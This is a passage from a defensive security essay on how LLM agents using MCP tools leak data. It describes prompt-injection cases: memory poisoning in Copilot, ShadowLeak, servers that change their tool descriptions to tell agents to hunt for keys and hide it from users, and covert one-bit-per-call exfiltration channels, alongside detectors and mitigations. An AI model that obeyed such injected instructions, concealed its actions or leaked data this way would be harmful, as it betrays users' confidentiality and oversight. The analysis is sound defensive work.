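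This leak needs no untrusted source or injected instruction. An agent that has only read_file and send_mail passes the three-question test, and the user may ask it to mail the budget to Dana in accounts. Runtime label tracking also allows the message, because Dana is the only recipient in the tool call and the server adds the second recipient after the check. A list of permitted domains wouldn't help either, since the copy travels through the same mail service as the original.

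The number of victims is unknown. Koi guessed about 300 organisations, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News (2025) counted 1,643 downloads in total and gave the upload date as 15 September, so the package can't have been part of anyone's routine for months, as Koi's post suggests it was.

Finding such behaviour requires reading the server's code or watching it run. In a test by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, MCP-scan flagged only four of 120 malicious servers, all with poisoned descriptions. Code analysis does not always help. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) assumes honest developers, so its scanner, MCP-BiFlow, looks only for mistakes.

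In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) run the servers instead. Their system, SandScope, plants recognisable fake secrets in files, environment variables and arguments, then looks for them in what the server returns to the model. It could start 35 of 100 server repositories. It reran 33 of them with better-chosen calls and found planted data in the output of 12. Some of the 12 may only have echoed their own arguments, which is often harmless. The method is weaker at detecting data the server sends elsewhere than data it returns, because the prototype records only some network activity. Tan and colleagues warn that finding no flow doesn't prove that none exists.

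Another detector, Connor, compares what a tool does with what it is supposed to do. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* reports that Connor scored 94.6% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and found two malicious servers in real use. The two servers are more persuasive evidence than the score, because the researchers assembled the test data themselves.

### Paths between sessions, agents and people

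A static scan covers the tools that an agent can use together, so it can miss an instruction that the agent saves in its notes and reads in a later session. Suppose the agent has fetch and a note-saving tool on Monday. On Friday it has read_file and send_mail, but not fetch. The scan passes both configurations because the first has no access to private data and the second appears to have no source of untrusted content.

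Embrace The Red demonstrated such a delayed injection against Copilot's long-term memory. The user uploaded a biography of Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions and asked for a summary. Copilot ended the summary by asking whether the information had been helpful, and either a yes or a no made it save a memory. From then on, whenever the user shared a password in a new conversation, Copilot displayed a page that sent the password to the researcher's server. Microsoft reported the memory attack fixed in December 2025. In April 2026, its documentation still said that the audit log does not record changes to Copilot's memory, so an administrator would find it hard to trace the leak back to the biography.

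The consumer version, Copilot Personal, had a related flaw called CoSnitch. According to the United Nations University, a web page could write instructions into the user's memory profile when the user asked for a summary, and the instructions remained after the user changed passwords or switched devices. The security company Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released a patch on 18 August 2026.

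Both the scan and the runtime check can be fixed. A scanner can label the memory-reading tool an untrusted source if any session that writes to the memory has an untrusted source. A runtime system can store each note's label with the note, so that text from a stranger is still labelled untrusted when the agent reads it again.

Shared files can carry an attacker's text between agents, as write_file and read_file could when the eight tools were split up. If the agents belong to different people, each configuration may pass a scan on its own machine, so someone has to scan them together, with an edge in the graph for the shared folder.

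A shared project can even add tools to the graph. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an account that opened 23 pull requests on other people's GitHub projects within 74 minutes on 10 August 2026. Seventeen would have added a remote MCP server to a configuration file. When Fogel's company, Pillar Security, reviewed the requests, none had been merged through GitHub's normal mechanism. If a maintainer had merged one of those 17, any agent that reads the project's configuration could have acquired the attacker's tools.

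A person can also complete the path. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which an injected email made Copilot find information in the user's inbox and hide it in a link as invisible characters. The data left only when the user clicked. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, and Amazon closed a similar route in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links. Copying is harder to prevent. If an employee pastes an agent's summary into a public support ticket, the leak happens outside the agent. A summary that draws on a confidential file may also look harmless to someone who hasn't read the file.

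### Roles that hide or change

A search tool can be a sink, just as fetch can, because it sends its query to the company that runs the search. This matters if an attacker runs the service or can see its logs.

ShadowLeak exploited the browsing tool in ChatGPT's Deep Research. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the user's Gmail and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. A correct label on the browsing tool would have exposed this flow. A firewall on the user's side might have missed it, because the request came from the provider's servers and might not appear in the company's own monitoring.

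*Silent Egress* (2026) judged leaks by observed network traffic, because data can leave through a tool call while the agent's written answer shows nothing unusual. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) found in its experiments that heavy leakage through tool arguments and repeated tool output depended on prompts written to cause it and was not a by-product of normal tasks. A search tool therefore deserves more attention in an agent that also reads strangers' text, which could contain such prompts.

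The graph can also miss sources of untrusted text. A tool that reads server logs sounds internal, but a log may contain text that an outsider typed into a public form. Hou and colleagues cite a flaw in an MCP server for Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, in which the contents of a log could influence a later tool call.

Making a private repository public can give an agent untrusted sources and a sink. Suppose an agent has read_file, and its GitHub tools work only on one private repository, where only trusted colleagues can write. It has no untrusted source and no sink. If the owner makes the repository public, list_issues and get_file_contents can return strangers' text, and create_pull_request can publish to anyone. Since read_file supplies the private data, the number of role assignments rises from zero to 2 × 1 × 1 = 2.

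The Deadbugz server offered two tools that worked normally, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. After a client had made three tool calls, the server began returning descriptions and prompts that told the agent to look for login keys and hide this from the user. A scanner that only requests the tool list makes no tool calls, so it would receive the harmless version however often it ran. A client that compared checksums of the tool definitions would detect the change, and Fogel recommends that it then ask the user for approval again. The trigger was also visible in the server's public source code.

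### Leaking one bit at a time

An implicit flow reveals a secret through the agent's choice of action, whereas the leaks described so far send the data in some form, as text in an address, a message or a file. Suppose an attacker's instruction makes the agent open one page on the attacker's site if the user's salary is above 50,000 and a different page if it isn't. Neither address contains the salary, so a filter that searches outgoing text for it finds nothing. But the site's log shows which of the two pages the agent opened, which reveals one bit (log₂ 2). Ten such questions, each chosen to halve the remaining range, would narrow a salary between 0 and 102,400 to a band of 100.

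This channel is slow, but how much that matters depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per call and one call every ten seconds, it carries 360 bits an hour, or 45 characters at eight bits each. A 128-bit access key would take 128 calls, about 21 minutes, while a one-megabyte document would take two and a half years. If the agent can choose among 1,024 pages, each call carries ten bits, so the key would take 13 calls and the document about three months.

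Mistakes slow the channel further. If the agent opens the wrong one of two pages 10% of the time, each call conveys at most

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits,

and the key needs at least 240 or so calls. Limits on the number of calls can therefore protect documents quite well. They do much less for a password or a single embarrassing fact.

Runtime tracking can catch the salary example if it labels the choice of a call as well as its arguments. FIDES's basic loop gives that choice the label of the whole context, so both page requests count as untrusted and secret. A program that treats fetch as a sink would block them. A tracker that follows only values copied into arguments would miss the leak, because both addresses are fixed and look harmless.

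*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) acknowledges that CaMeL can leak data through timing, errors and the number of times a loop runs. If a program requests a harmless page once for each unit of a secret number, the site's log reveals the number. The paper suggests capping such loops, combining repeated requests into one, or switching to a strict mode that either blocks calls that change something or asks the user about them. A cap of ten requests still allows 11 possible counts (0 to 10), so each loop can leak about 3.5 bits (log₂ 11). The strict mode would help only if page requests counted as calls that change something, and it might miss a tool labelled read-only.

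According to Embrace The Red, Google and OpenAI let their assistants automatically open or display only public addresses already in their search indexes. Embrace The Red recommends this restriction but notes that small amounts of data can still get out. The restriction stops an agent from making up an address that contains a password, but an attacker could still try to send information through the agent's choice of public pages.

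An observer may be able to infer private information from an agent's actions without injecting anything. If a user asks an agent to compare clinics for a particular illness and then find a nearby pharmacy, the sequence of sites suggests the diagnosis. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) cites one attack that infers private information from the domains an agent visits and another that analyses encrypted traffic between users and agents in the cloud. It argues that content filters, checks on whether an action fits the task, and information-flow controls all struggle with such leaks because each action is legitimate. A strict enough policy could forbid web visits after the agent reads anything private, but then the agent couldn't compare the clinics.

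### Harms that are not leaks

Security engineers usually divide harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *Trust No AI* sorts prompt-injection attacks the same way. The three roles in a data-leak flow cover only confidentiality. The separate check for destructive flows covers some losses of integrity and availability, such as deleted files, but not wrong answers.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues describe a server that returns a genuine system log with a false note saying that someone has already resolved any security problems in it. A user who asks whether the machine is safe may then get the wrong answer, even though no data has leaked and no file has changed. In their tests, malicious tool output succeeded in every trial on all ten combinations of application and model. A server can also use the protocol's own features to make the user's model do unrelated work at the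 user's expense.

False records, such as those in an assistant's memory, can last longer than a false answer. Embrace The Red's injected documents could make Copilot store a memory that the user was 102 years old, or delete memories the user wanted to keep. In the CoSnitch case, poisoned memory could lead the assistant to present real security warnings as harmless.

A scanner could check for the risk of misleading answers, but that risk requires only an untrusted source and a person who believes the answer. The check would flag every agent that reads the web, so it couldn't help anyone choose between configurations. The user has to look at the original log or document when an answer matters.

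### What would catch each gap

In the table, a network restriction means a list of permitted destinations that covers the agent and any servers on the same machine. For leaks that begin with injected text, this list limits where the data can go but doesn't stop the injection.

| Gap | Finer label | Runtime tracking | Network restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window loads images or shows links | yes, if the application counts as a sink | yes, if the program checks each answer before display | partly; a permitted service relayed EchoLeak's data |
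| Tool description acts as a source | yes, if it marks unknown servers' descriptions as untrusted | yes, with the same marking, but every session then starts untrusted | partly |
| Server sends data out by itself | no | no | only for a local server that contacts an unlisted host |
| Memory carries text into a later session | yes, on the tool that reads the memory | yes, if the store keeps the labels | partly |
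| Agents share a workspace | only if one scan covers all of them | only if every agent keeps the labels | partly |
| Person copies the output onward | no | no, once the text has left the application | no |
| Query leaves the machine | yes | yes, if the policy treats the query as outbound | yes, for unlisted hosts |
| Private repository becomes public | no, the label goes out of date | yes, if the program checks the repository at each call | no, the host is the same |
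| Server changes its tools after the scan | no | only if the client also compares definitions | partly |
| Choice or number of calls reveals a secret | partly, if every visible call counts as a sink | yes for labels on the whole context, no for labels on copied values | partly, if the attacker can't see the permitted hosts |
| Normal browsing reveals private facts | no | no, unless it blocks the task | no |
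| False answers or records | partly, for tools that change records | partly, for changes to records but not for answers | no |
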